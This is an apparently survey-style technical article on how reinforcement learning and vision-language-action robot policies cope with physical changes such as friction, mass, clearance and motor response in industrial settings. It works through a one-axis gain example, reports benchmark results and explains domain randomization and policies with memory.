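# Robustness of reinforcement learning agents to physical change in industrial settings

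## Reinforcement learning in industry and the physical changes it meets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for their results, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to make robots handle parts and plan paths, to control manufacturing processes and to optimise energy systems, according to *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025).

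Agents do most of their learning in simulation. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) points out that the usual algorithms need millions of interactions to produce a usable result, and that on real equipment those interactions take time, wear out hardware and can be unsafe. After training, the agent is deployed on a physical machine, where conditions change. A supplier may deliver plugs that are slightly too wide, a gearbox may wear, or a sensor may warm up. An agent that worked well on its first day may then slow down, waste material or fail.

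### The agent, its policy and its return

In the experiments of *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a UR3e, a small industrial arm, pushes an electrical connector into a socket. At every time step, the agent receives an observation containing a compact numerical encoding of sensor data, the arm's own motion, and the forces and torques at its tool. Its action sets target speeds along two horizontal axes and about the vertical one. *SHaRe-RL* leaves the arm's absolute position along these axes out of the observation so that the agent does not overfit to one fixed geometry. In the main experiments the reward is sparse, meaning that the agent earns it only when a classifier recognises a completed insertion.

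The state is everything about the arm, plug and socket that affects what happens next, including quantities that no sensor measures. The policy is the learned rule that maps the agent's observations to actions. Here it is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over speeds, compressed into the permitted range.

Reinforcement learning tasks are usually described mathematically as Markov decision processes. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, defines one by four components: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward function R, and a transition function P, or dynamics, that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards reduced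 by a discount factor γ. The basic definition assumes that the agent sees the full state, that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that P and R never change.

Factories break the assumption that P never changes. To make the break visible, let the dynamics depend on a list of physical parameters ξ, such as the clearance between plug and socket, the friction between them, the stiffness of the gripper and the strength of the motors, and write P(s′ | s, a; ξ). Every policy π then has an expected return for each physical setting:

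J(π, ξ) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | π, ξ ]

If the agent earns a reward of 1 for a completed insertion and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1, then J(π, ξ) is the probability that the insertion succeeds.

For a fixed policy π, the return J(π, ξ) varies with the physical conditions ξ. Designers usually train around nominal conditions ξ₀, the values they assume are normal, and a high J(π, ξ₀) is weak evidence that the return will be high under other conditions. The drop, J(π, ξ₀) − J(π, ξ), measures how much return the policy loses when conditions change. The regret is the gap between J(π, ξ) and the best return that any policy could reach at the new ξ. The drop can be large even when the regret is small, because some changes make the task harder for every policy.

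*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) uses the CartPole task, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, but not gravity, mass or pole length. Reasonable changes to gravity or pole length did not reduce the performance of a near-optimal fixed agent. A steady sideways force on the cart did, and stronger forces reduced it more. Once that force exceeded the agent's own push, performance dropped completely, but regret was zero because no policy could have kept the pole upright. This agent chose each push by simulating the equations of motion one step ahead, so its tolerance of wrong gravity may not carry over to a trained neural network. The example does show that a change in ξ does not always reduce performance.

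### What counts as a physical change

A physical novelty is a change in a physical property of an object, a machine or its surroundings that training did not include. Repainting the socket is a purely visual change because it alters the camera image but not P. Asking the robot to seat the plug only halfway changes the goal, and therefore R. Balloch similarly distinguishes the domain (S, A and P) from the task (the reward and the best solutions), but a physical change often affects both, since the best way to push a plug into a stiffer socket may be different.

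*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a set of test tasks built on the video game Angry Birds, illustrates physical change with a bowling example. The lane becomes slippery while the ball, pins and goal stay the same, so the player has to roll the ball differently. Each test task must be designed so that no solution can avoid the change and the old solution no longer works. In industrial plants, by contrast, many physical changes require no new behaviour.

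A miscalibrated sensor fits the definition less neatly because it changes what the agent observes but not how the plant responds. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) treats everything except the agent's decision-making as part of the environment, including sensors and the robot's body. This convention is also sensible for a factory, because the policy observes the plant only through its sensors. Under it, ξ can include both a calibration offset and a friction coefficient.

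Physical changes arise in five places, and in each they can be sudden or take the form of drift, a slow change such as wear or fouling. *Embodied Intelligence for Flexible Manufacturing* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots in factories, mentions several of the cases below: uncertain part geometry, grinding tools that become dull, thermal cameras whose readings shift with the ambient temperature, and vibration.

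| Where the change arises | Sudden | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Workpiece | A new batch of plugs deviates from the drawing | Moulded parts change size as the mould wears |
| Tool | A technician fits gripper fingers of a different stiffness | A grinding disc removes less metal as its abrasive wears |
| Machine | A replacement motor delivers less torque | Deposits build up in a heat exchanger |
| Sensor | A collision shifts the zero point of a force sensor | A thermal camera's readings move with the ambient temperature |
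| Surroundings | A neighbouring press starts up and shakes the work cell | The hall warms over the summer and lubricants thin |

A sudden change is a step in ξ from one value to another, while drift is a path with no obvious moment at which to react. Research on novelty has mostly studied sudden changes. Balloch defines a novelty as a "sudden, unanticipatable, previously unseen change" and leaves gradual change to later work. The changes in the right-hand column do not meet this definition because they are slow and any maintenance engineer expects them, but they can still be missing from a policy's training.

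A physical change may fall inside or outside the range of values used in training. If designers trained the policy at a single ξ₀, every change falls outside. If the simulator drew clearances between 0.05 and 0.5 mm, a plug with 0.1 mm of clearance falls inside and one with 0.02 mm does not. Checking each parameter against its range can miss two kinds of change. First, each parameter may lie within its limits while the combination, such as a tight socket and a weak motor, never occurred in training. Second, values that were rare in the simulator may be common in the plant, as when sockets are tight all week. Boult and colleagues allow such a change in proportions to count as novelty even when no new object appears.

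### Changed objects and changed effects of actions

NovGrid is a grid world, a simple board on which an agent collects keys, opens doors and walks to a goal. Balloch and colleagues change the rules partway through, and their ontology distinguishes changed objects from changed effects of actions. An object changes if, for example, the door needs the blue key instead of the yellow one. On the factory floor, a tighter socket would be a change of this kind. The effect of an action changes if the command to move forward carries the agent two squares instead of one. A weakened motor also changes the effect of an action, because the same command now produces less movement.

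Both kinds of change alter P, but the tight socket does so only while the plug touches it, whereas the weak motor does so for every movement in every task. The cause can be hard to identify from the data alone. When a plug slips in the gripper, there may be oil on the plug (a changed object) or the gripper pads may have worn smooth (a changed effect of the grasping action). The force readings could look much the same in both cases, so they may not show whether to clean the plug or replace the pads.

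The ontology has two further dimensions. One separates properties of a single thing, such as mass, from relations between things, such as the clearance between plug and socket. The other concerns the best solution, which can become longer (a barrier novelty), become shorter (a shortcut) or keep its length while its content changes (a delta novelty). Shortcuts are easy to overlook in a plant. If a new coating lets plugs slide in twice as fast, the old policy succeeds as often as before and J does not fall, but regret rises because the policy now takes longer than necessary.

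Balloch and colleagues keep the goal and the size of the observation and action spaces fixed, so their scheme does not cover a retrofit that adds a sensor.

### Is novelty in the object or in the agent's knowledge?

Researchers disagree about what makes a change novel. Langley (2020), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, describes environments and how they can change over time, treating novelty as a change in the world. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, argue that novelty is a relation between an environment and a particular agent, not a property of things. For example, a mass spectrometer is new to the patient but routine to the doctor. They formally define an aspect of the environment as novel if the agent cannot derive it from its knowledge.

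They cite earlier work by Boult as an example of the view they reject, but the 2020 framework is closer to theirs than this suggests. In it, a state of the world is novel if it differs by more than a set threshold from every state the agent has met so far, whether or not the agent remembers them. The two definitions can still give different answers, because the framework compares a state with the agent's history and theirs compares it with the agent's knowledge. Suppose a policy met worn gripper pads early in training and later lost the skill of handling them. Worn pads are then familiar by its history but novel by its knowledge. The reverse holds for an agent that has never lifted a heavy part but can work out from lighter ones how a heavy one will behave.

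For a plant, training history is the more usable standard because engineers can look up which values of ξ the simulator drew, while nobody can list everything a neural network can derive. However, *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) also counts as novel any conditions that violate the designers' explicit or implicit assumptions, and a plant can violate those assumptions in ways that no training log records. Training history also does not settle whether an agent must notice a change. Holder and colleagues report that in SAIL-ON, a research programme that the US defence agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023, some agents withstood novelties without adapting, and how well an agent coped did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change.

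### Why industry is a hard case

Xu and colleagues think factories may well be the first place where learning robots are used on a large scale, because conditions there are relatively stable and procedures relatively standard. They add that this advantage is shrinking as manufacturers increasingly make many products in small batches on one line. Small batches make it hard to pay for the precision of a dedicated line, but the work still requires the same accuracy, often ±0.05 mm in car assembly.

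At such tolerances, a slight error in the position or angle of a part can jam an insertion or raise the contact forces. The method in *From Reach to Insert* (2026) succeeded in 67% of attempts at a clearance of 0.05 mm, its hardest setting. In *InsertAnything* (2026), a single policy trained only on a simulated hexagonal insertion reached a 95.0% success rate across eight real tasks it had not trained on. This is impressive transfer from simulation, but on a line that inserts a part every thirty seconds, that rate would mean about six failures an hour.

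Learning during operation is difficult because a plant can tolerate few failed trials. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) concludes from one real installation that such learning looks feasible there, provided that the agent explores safely and learns from little data. It also reports delayed rewards and a state that the agent can only partly observe. One site is limited evidence, but limited sensing is a problem elsewhere too. Xu and colleagues note that when a robot tightens a bolt, the camera shows only the bolt's end and none of the physics inside the joint. Industrial runs also last for months, so drift too slow to show in an afternoon's experiment can accumulate. In the process industries, *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds a persistent gap between success in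 simulation and practical deployment, and tentatively attributes it to the amount of data that many algorithms need.

Engineers and researchers have responded with four broad strategies, and they disagree about which to rely on most. The first models the likely changes in simulation before deployment, so that J(π, ξ) is high on average over the settings the plant is expected to produce. The second trains for the worst case and requires an acceptable J(π, ξ) at every setting in a stated uncertainty set, the range of dynamics the policy must withstand. The third lets π change after ξ has changed, because its supporters believe nobody can list every future change in advance. The fourth, favoured by more cautious control engineers, keeps a conventional controller in charge and gives the learned policy only as much authority as that controller can take back.

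## What physical changes do to a policy that stays fixed

If a plant installs a trained policy and never updates it, some physical changes will barely affect its performance and others will make it fail outright. The size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect, and even a machine with one moving axis can show why.

### One axis and one learned gain

A slide carries a part to a target position. At every step a sensor measures the remaining error e, and the policy commands a movement of k·e towards the target, where k is the gain that the policy learned in training. The slide then moves b times the commanded distance. The number b is the machine's response to a command: 1 for the machine as designed, less if a worn belt slips, more if a technician fits a larger drive pulley. The error after the step is

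eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − bk·eₜ = (1 − bk)·eₜ

Each step therefore multiplies the error by (1 − bk). The error shrinks toward zero when this factor is between −1 and 1, that is, when bk is between 0 and 2.

When training at b = 1 with a reward that favours speed, the best gain is k = 1, which removes the whole error in one step. The table shows how many steps this gain and a more cautious gain of 0.5 each need to bring a 1 mm error within ±0.05 mm.

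| Machine response b | Factor at k = 1 | Steps at k = 1 | Factor at k = 0.5 | Steps at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.75 | 11 |
| 1 (nominal) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1.8 | −0.8 | 14 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | never | −0.1 | 2 |
| 4 | −3 | never | −1 | never |

With k = 1 and a machine at half strength (b = 0.5), the error halves at each step. The line slows down, but every part still arrives. Weaker machines also get every part there, but take longer. At b = 2.2, the error is multiplied by −1.2 at each step. Every correction overshoots the target and leaves a larger error on the other side, so an initial error of 1 mm grows to more than 6 mm after ten steps.

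In this example, someone monitoring the plant could see the failure coming from the cycle time but not from the success rate. In the row for b = 1.8, the policy still places every part correctly, but it needs fourteen steps instead of one. With a slightly stronger response, it would never finish.

The gain of 0.5 stays stable up to b = 4, twice the range of the faster gain, but takes five steps instead of one under nominal conditions. A reward for speed at b = 1 does not favour the lower gain.

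Delay shrinks the margin further. If the policy acts on an error that is one step old, the loop is stable only while bk stays below 1, so on the nominal machine the error already oscillates indefinitely at k = 1. If a constant push shifts the slide by a distance d at every step, the error settles at d/(bk) instead of zero, and halving the gain doubles this offset. Control engineers usually remove such offsets with integral action, a part of the command that keeps growing as long as the error persists.

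Integral action also works with a learned controller. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) trained a controller in a simulation reconstructed from a single discharge to hold the height of the hot plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device. With an integral term, the fixed controller followed the same reference without retuning on four reconstructed plants, including the one used in training. It removed the initial offset in about 10 to 19 milliseconds on each. The test was done in simulation. In one transfer case, a conventional controller tracked more accurately than the learned controller without the integral term.

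### A neural policy's margin is not known in advance

For the slide, an engineer can calculate the limit, b = 2/k, directly from k. A neural network has no single k. The nearest equivalent is its local gain, the rate at which the action changes when the observation changes slightly, which can vary between states. It might be 0.5 far from the target and 1.9 close to it. On the nominal machine both regions converge, so the return J(π, ξ₀) barely reflects the difference. Near the target, however, a response only 10% stronger would make the error grow. Once overshoots carry the machine into states that never occurred in training, it depends on network outputs that training has not shaped.

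In practice, people find the margin by changing the physics and measuring what happens. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained one stabilising controller on an accurate model and another on a poor approximation. The controller trained on the accurate model worked on the laboratory hardware without fine-tuning and withstood disturbances. The other looked successful in simulation but was brittle in the laboratory. A sensitivity analysis, which uses derivatives to estimate how strongly each parameter affects the controlled system, traced much of the failure to one damping parameter that the poor model left out. The paper also estimated the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which a controller can still bring the system back, and found that it was smallest for the mismatched controller. This is the many-dimensional version of a slide running close to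 b = 2.

### Regret in the CartPole experiment

Prediction error can mislead as a substitute for such measurements, because a physical change can increase it without harming performance. Its advantage is that a plant can compute it without waiting for failures. In CartPole, the agent of Boult and colleagues tolerated wrong gravity and reasonable changes in the strength of its own push. It failed only at the extremes, where the push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately swung the pole past the permitted 12 degrees.

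This is probably because the agent has only two actions, pushing left or right. A wrong value for the strength of the push distorts its one-step forecast of where the pole will go but rarely changes which action is better, whereas the steady sideways force does change it.

Boult and colleagues measured both effects using a dissimilarity score and regret. The dissimilarity score is the average squared difference between the next observation that the agent's model of the old world predicts and the one that the new world produces. Regret is the agent's loss minus the loss that the best available action would have incurred, where the loss is 1 at each step where the pole or cart leaves its limits and 0 otherwise. Dissimilarity rose with both the change in pushing strength and the sideways force. At moderate levels, both produced a large dissimilarity, but only the sideways force produced regret.

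A factory needs to measure both regret and the drop in return after a physical change. Regret alone has been used to conclude that a near-optimal agent can ignore any novelty with zero regret, but regret is also zero when a sideways force overpowers every policy. If return falls sharply while regret stays small, no other policy would do much better, and someone has to repair the machine or relax the task. If the drop and the regret are both large, a better policy exists for the changed machine.

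### NovPhy: a test where the old solution stops working

CartPole is forgiving because one of two crude actions is usually good enough. NovPhy, a set of Angry Birds tasks by Gamage and colleagues, is at the other extreme. The agent chooses where to release a bird from a slingshot to destroy pigs. NovPhy pairs each of eight novelties with five physical scenarios (a single force, several forces, rolling, falling and sliding), for 40 combinations.

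Eleven computer agents took part. Three followed hand-written strategies from an Angry Birds competition, and one shot at random. Six were versions of two deep reinforcement learning agents: a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each possible action and takes the highest-valued one, and a "relational" network with a module for relations between objects. Both agents had one version with a fixed policy, one that kept training, and one with an added component for fast adaptation. The last agent searched by trial and error for a shot that worked and then repeated it.

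The learning agents that needed training were trained only on normal tasks. Every agent then played 40 trials per combination, each with 1 to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 novel ones. The 47 human volunteers, none of them experienced players, had only four novel tasks per trial. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed in the second half of the novel tasks, when any adaptation should have taken effect. Datalab and Eagle's Wing are two of the hand-written agents.

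| Novelty | Humans | DQN, fixed | Relational, fixed | DQN, adapting | Datalab | Eagle's Wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs or blocks in a new colour | 95 | 65 | 54 | 79 | 37 | 40 |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85 | 6 | 7 | 73 | 5 | 5 |
| An existing updraught becomes stronger | 78 | 7 | 5 | 56 | 3 | 8 |
| Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 69 | 10 | 8 | 75 | 10 | 30 |
| The slingshot moves to the other side | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
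| Gravity points upwards | 92 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The updraught becomes a downdraught | 78 | 7 | 4 | 45 | 8 | 9 |
| A storm starts after the first bird | 76 | 27 | 29 | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Mean of the eight | 84 | 15 | 13 | 44 | 10 | 13 |

The fixed policies did best on the change of colour, which is not a physical change. On the other seven novelties they passed about 8% of tasks on average. The scenario mattered less than the novelty. Across scenarios, the fixed DQN's pass rate ranged from 7% with several forces to 24% with rolling, and people's ranged from 79% to 88%. The remaining agents also did poorly. The two versions that kept training averaged 19% and 16%, the trial-and-error searcher averaged 18%, and the simplest hand-written agent, which only shoots at pigs, averaged 1%.

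People correctly noticed the novelty in 96% of trials, after an average of 1.07 novel tasks, but they did not always need to notice it to adapt. When the updraught grew stronger in the single-force scenario, players adjusted their aim equally well whether or not they had reported a change. The adapting DQN overtook people on the magnetic blocks only after far more practice, and it received a signal from the testbed when the novelty began.

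The zeros come from the game's trajectory planner, which was supplied with the game rather than trained. The agents relied on it to choose a release point, and it assumes normal gravity and a slingshot on the usual side. Even the adapting agents could not correct it. Industrial robots have a similar structure when a learned policy sends targets to a conventional motion controller, so a wrong assumption in the controller could cause failures even when the policy is good.

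NovPhy uses changes selected to make the old solution fail, so it does not measure how often an ordinary change in a plant would do this much harm. Experiments that vary one physical quantity by a known amount are more useful for that. The Real-World RL suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released in 2020, was an early systematic attempt. It let experimenters change quantities such as pole length or joint damping between episodes, suddenly or gradually, in standard simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and walking. More recent experiments cover manipulation, and their results point to a few recurring causes.

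### Commands with too much or too little effect

Joint friction is the closest real counterpart to a fall in b, because it makes the same command produce less movement. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, tested its effect on vision-language-action (VLA) models controlling a simulated seven-joint arm. VLA models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They learn largely from recorded demonstrations, not by trial and error, but once frozen they operate in the same loop of command, movement and next observation as a reinforcement learning policy.

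Raising the simulator's friction scale from 1 to 150, 200 or 300 in one joint at a time cut average success from 96.6% to 61.4%, 57.7% and 55.1% respectively for the policy π0.5, and from 95.8% to 52.4%, 48.8% and 46.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. These multiples are extreme, and most of the drop had already occurred at 150.

The success rates behind the averages differ widely between joints. At a scale of 150, π0.5 succeeded in 87.9% of attempts with friction in joint 5 (counting from 0 at the base) but in only 9.6% with friction in joint 3. The effect depends on how far a task moves the joint and how much that joint moves the gripper. A maintenance team that knows only that friction has risen somewhere in the arm therefore can't predict the drop in success rate well.

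Part of this loss was avoidable. Stiff joints could still reach every position the tasks required, and when Jo and colleagues attached a learned correction module to the same frozen policy, success with friction in joint 2 rose from 46.6% to 63.0%, so at least 16 points of the loss were regret. When joint 1 was locked, success was zero with or without the module, possibly because many of the tasks had become impossible.

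They also locked a joint for some time, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the lock lasted, the less often the policy finished the task. By the time the joint was released, the arm had moved into states the policy could not recover from, even with normal physics. Training with noisy commands did not help much either. A version of π0.5 trained this way scored 59.4% at a friction scale of 150, slightly below the ordinary version. Random errors partly cancel over many steps, while friction pushes the result in the same direction each time.

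The problem is worse without feedback. *APEX* (2026) replayed recorded commands for a peg insertion while raising a joint friction coefficient from 0 to 30. Success fell from 20% to 7%, and the tracking error rose from 20.6 to 26.4 thousandths of a radian. At one joint with half a metre of arm beyond it, the extra 5.8 thousandths of a radian would move the tip by almost 3 mm, and few assembly clearances are that large.

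A heavier load also weakens the effect of a command, though feedback can compensate up to a point. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) tested a learned policy on 1,000 new boxes with random properties, and the policy succeeded with 94.1% of them. Mass had almost no correlation with success (−0.08) but a moderate one with episode length (0.39). Heavy boxes mostly took longer, as the slide does at b = 0.5.

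Larger overloads do cause failures. *Embracing Bulky Objects with Humanoid Robots* (2025) trained a humanoid on a cylinder of one fixed size, then tested it in a second simulator. At the standard 3 kg, it moved cylinders, cuboids and spheres every time. At 7 kg, success fell to 93% for cylinders, 87% for spheres and 80% for cuboids. In *HLO-AMP* (2026), which trained a policy to carry boxes, tripling the range of masses to an average load of 10.3 kg cut success to half its nominal level. The robot had reached the limit of its actuators' strength, so much of that drop was probably not regret.

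External pushes three times as strong as those used in training hardly affected the same policy, and its success rate stayed at 98% of nominal. The robot dropped the box slightly more often (29.1% of the time instead of 26.8%), but it could pick the box up again and finish within the time allowed. This kind of recovery isn't possible in many industrial tasks, because a dropped part may be scrap.

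### Contacts that no longer hold

A grip or a seated part works only within limits. In the simplest model of a grasp, an object slips when its weight mg exceeds μN, where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the total force with which the fingers press. A change in m or μ makes no difference until this limit is crossed, and then the object falls. The model predicts that halving μ does as much harm as doubling m, which can be tested.

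Berndt, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured both in *PiHand*. Their simulated hands had to pick up objects absent from training and move them along a set path. The team trained policies by reinforcement learning with three kinds of exploration: directly over hand movements, within a learned repertoire of human hand movements, and within a repertoire of hands interacting with objects. They then froze each policy and changed one physical quantity at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent.

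| Condition | Direct exploration | Hand movements only | Hands with objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (friction 0.7) | 58.5 | 62.8 | 72.4 |
| Half the friction | 53.8 | 58.5 | 68.5 |
| Twice the friction | 63.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 |
| Twice the mass | 48.2 | 40.3 | 71.4 |
| Four times the mass | 27.6 | 20.6 | 64.0 |

The results don't match the prediction. Halving the friction lowered every policy's performance by 4 to 5 points, while doubling the mass lowered the three policies' performance by 10, 22 and 1 points, so slipping cannot fully explain the losses. A spring-like controller holds the hands' joints at the positions the policy commands, so a heavy object probably also pulls the fingers away from those positions, and some grasps tolerate this better than others.

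The middle column should worry anyone choosing a policy, because the policy that had practised only hand movements beat direct exploration under nominal conditions but lost to it when the mass doubled. The ranking at ξ₀ did not carry over to other values of ξ. Berndt and colleagues ran this test on one trained policy per method, and separate training runs differed by several points, so the small friction losses are less reliable than the large mass losses. They also used a loose success criterion, which required the object to stay within 10 cm of its path. When they tightened this to 5 cm and changed nothing else, success for direct exploration fell from 59.1% to 37.2%, averaged over three runs. Industrial tolerances are far tighter, so a policy that looks robust at 10 cm may have no margin for physical change at 0.05 mm.

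Changes in friction can be harmless. *RL-100* (2025), which trained policies on real robots, changed the surface in a bowling task and a task of pushing a T-shaped block. Both policies kept a 100% success rate without retraining. In the pushing task at least, the surface change acts much like a moderate change in b, because the robot can push again if the block stops short.

Policies tolerate changes in geometry less well because geometry determines where contact occurs. In *HLO-AMP*, success stayed at 87 to 99% of nominal with boxes 15% larger or smaller than the training range, but fell to between 65 and 75% at 30%. Size affected success more than mass or pushes did. The paper attributes this to the policy's input, the positions of the centres of the box's faces, which only partly capture a change in grasp. The humanoid in *Embracing Bulky Objects with Humanoid Robots* handled shapes it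 had never trained on when it had a module that encoded the object's geometry, but failed with every shape without the module.

Results on clearance are mixed. The method in *From Reach to Insert* often failed at 0.05 mm, whereas the policies of *InsertAnything* inserted real parts at a nominal clearance of 0.02 mm without fine-tuning. They also lowered peak contact forces when the hole was slightly out of its expected position. A fixed policy can evidently succeed at tight clearance, but the two methods differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the results.

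### Changes that the observations do not reveal

Suppose two cartons look the same but only one is full. A policy that acts only on the current camera image must give the same first command for both, because it receives the same input. The difference in weight is harmless if one command works for both cartons. But if the full carton needs a firm grip, the light one needs a gentle grip, and no grip works for both, even the best policy of this kind will fail with one of them.

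Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, tested whether policies adjust to an object's weight when there is a visible clue to it. In simulation, Xu added visible contents to some open mugs and bowls, raising their mass to between 8 and 25 times the default. Success fell for all six policies tested, most for π0-FAST (from 93% to 74%) and π0.5 (from 90% to 77%). Xu then compared the ten commands that followed each grasp. For most policies, these commands differed no more between full and empty containers than between repeated attempts with the same container. Two policies did change their movement, but they lifted the heavier object faster, whereas people lift heavy objects more slowly.

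So when these policies succeeded with a full mug, it was generally because their usual movement happened to be sufficient. This is a form of robustness, but it does not guarantee success with an even heavier mug.

The experiment also shows that a test of added mass can pick up the effects of other changes. With sealed containers, where the written instruction was the only clue to the contents, one policy's success fell from 71% to 12% when both the wording and the mass changed. When Xu changed only the wording, success fell nearly as far, and the added mass accounted for at most 8 further points in any policy. The test with visible contents has no matching control. The contents changed the image as well as the mass, so the losses may not be due to weight alone.

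*PhyDEX* (2026) removed the visual clue. Its real-world tests use three printed cubes that look identical: one uniform, one with a metal insert near a corner that shifts its centre of mass, and one hollow and light, which the robot handles with low-friction tape on its fingers. Most policies scored close to zero on the overall benchmark, and the best vision-only policy averaged 6%. Adding the physical property as an input raised success by 12.5% for one policy and by 24% for another, which had force sensing. Missing information therefore caused only some of the failures, since these policies often failed even with this input.

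## The case for modelling physical changes in simulation before deployment

A policy trained only on lifting empty cartons has had no chance to learn to lift full ones. The most direct remedy is to fill some of the cartons in the simulator, vary whatever else may change in the plant, and keep training until the policy can handle these changes. Supporters of this approach argue that after installation is a worse time to fix the policy, because someone must first notice the change, then gather data on a machine that is already making scrap, and correct the policy while production is held up.

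Simulated failures cost almost nothing, whereas in some tasks even real successes are too expensive to learn from. In *Simulation-Based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills*, Lämmle, Bálint and colleagues (2026) used simulation to train a robot to mount electrical terminals on a metal rail. Each terminal has a plastic hook that bends and snaps into place, and most such hooks resist removal. On a real robot, someone would have to pry off or replace the terminal after every success. One simulated training run could use up to 100,000 movements of at most ten seconds each, which could take more than eleven days of uninterrupted motion on the real machine. The team ran five of these simulated runs at once.

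A simulator can also produce rare changes often enough to learn from. If a gearbox on the real line seizes once in three years, a policy trained there sees one example in that time, but an engineer can make the simulated gearbox seize in every tenth episode. Before the machine arrives, the engineer can also run the finished policy over a grid of physical settings and see where its return J(π, ξ) falls. Fixing a weakness found at that stage takes another training run. This test doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, so even people who distrust simulated training can use it.

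### Domain randomization step by step

Domain randomization is the standard way to put physical variation into training. An engineer who uses it proceeds as follows.

1. Choose the physical parameters that may change and could affect the result, such as clearance, friction, part position and motor strength. Omissions matter. The brittle controller in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* failed largely because its model left out one damping parameter.
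2. Set a range for each parameter. Drawings give the tolerances of parts, data sheets give sensor noise, and measurements on the machine give much of the rest. Lämmle and colleagues moved the rail by up to 5 mm in either direction, turned it by up to 3°, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 N to the measured forces.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a setting ξ at random from these ranges and keep it until the episode ends.
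4. Let the policy act, and update it from the rewards as usual.
5. Repeat with new settings until the average return stops improving.

Training then searches for the policy π that maximizes

E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

where p(ξ) is the distribution that the designers chose in the second step. The learning algorithm estimates this average from the episodes it runs. It needs no formula for how ξ affects the return, so the method works with almost any simulator and any learning algorithm.

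The choice of p(ξ) also determines which conditions the policy can fail in and still have the highest average return. In the slide example, the error changes by a factor of (1 − bk) at each step, where b is the machine's response and k is the policy's gain. Suppose the agent receives 1 for placing the part within ±0.05 mm, loses 0.03 per step, and has 20 steps. On a nominal machine (b = 1), a fast gain of 1 needs one step and returns 0.97, while a slow gain of 0.5 needs five steps and returns 0.85. On a strong machine (b = 2.2), the fast gain never finishes and returns −0.6, while the slow gain needs two steps and returns 0.94. If strong machines make up a share q of the simulated episodes and the rest are nominal, the fast gain averages 0.97 − 1.57q and the slow one 0.85 + 0.09q. The slow gain has the higher average only when q exceeds about 7%. Below that share, training on the average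 return selects the fast gain, which fails on every strong machine even though the training set included them.

Designers can correct this by simulating a dangerous condition more often than it occurs in the plant, or by increasing the penalty for failure. Training against the worst case removes the dependence on q but has its own drawback.

Adding noise to a simulator so that a robot will not rely on the simulator's exact details goes back at least to Jakobi's work in 1995. Tobin and colleagues coined the term "domain randomization" in 2017. They trained an object detector on rendered images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2018, Peng and colleagues randomized physical properties instead, including masses, friction and damping, and a real arm then pushed a puck to its target without further training. OpenAI used the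 same approach for a robot hand that turned a block in its fingers in 2018 and manipulated a Rubik's cube in 2019.

### How a policy with memory infers the physics

Peng and colleagues and OpenAI both used policies with memory, and the slide example shows why. If b can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 4, a fixed gain must stay below 0.5 to be stable across the whole range, so suppose the designers choose 0.4. A policy with memory can do better after one step. Its memory holds the commanded movement u and the slide's actual movement m, and because m = bu, the policy can calculate b as m/u. It can then divide the remaining error by b to get the next command and finish on the second step.

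| Machine response b | Steps with a fixed gain of 0.4 | Steps with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |

A neural network does not carry out this division explicitly. A recurrent network passes a list of numbers from each step to the next, and training adjusts what those numbers record. If ξ differs between episodes, a network that records how the machine responded to recent commands gets more reward than one that doesn't. Training with a fixed ξ gives the network nothing to infer, so its memory won't help with physical change. OpenAI found signs of this inference in its robot hand. When the team erased the network's memory mid-task, the hand slowed down and then recovered its speed over the next few moves.

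A policy that takes account of how the arm moves can tell apart two cartons that look identical but differ in weight once the arm begins to lift, because the heavier one rises more slowly. The first command still has to be safe for both, and sensor noise can hide the difference if the first movement is small. Some quantities also have no effect on the motion until it is too late to respond. For example, a policy that grips a part without slipping learns only that the friction was sufficient.

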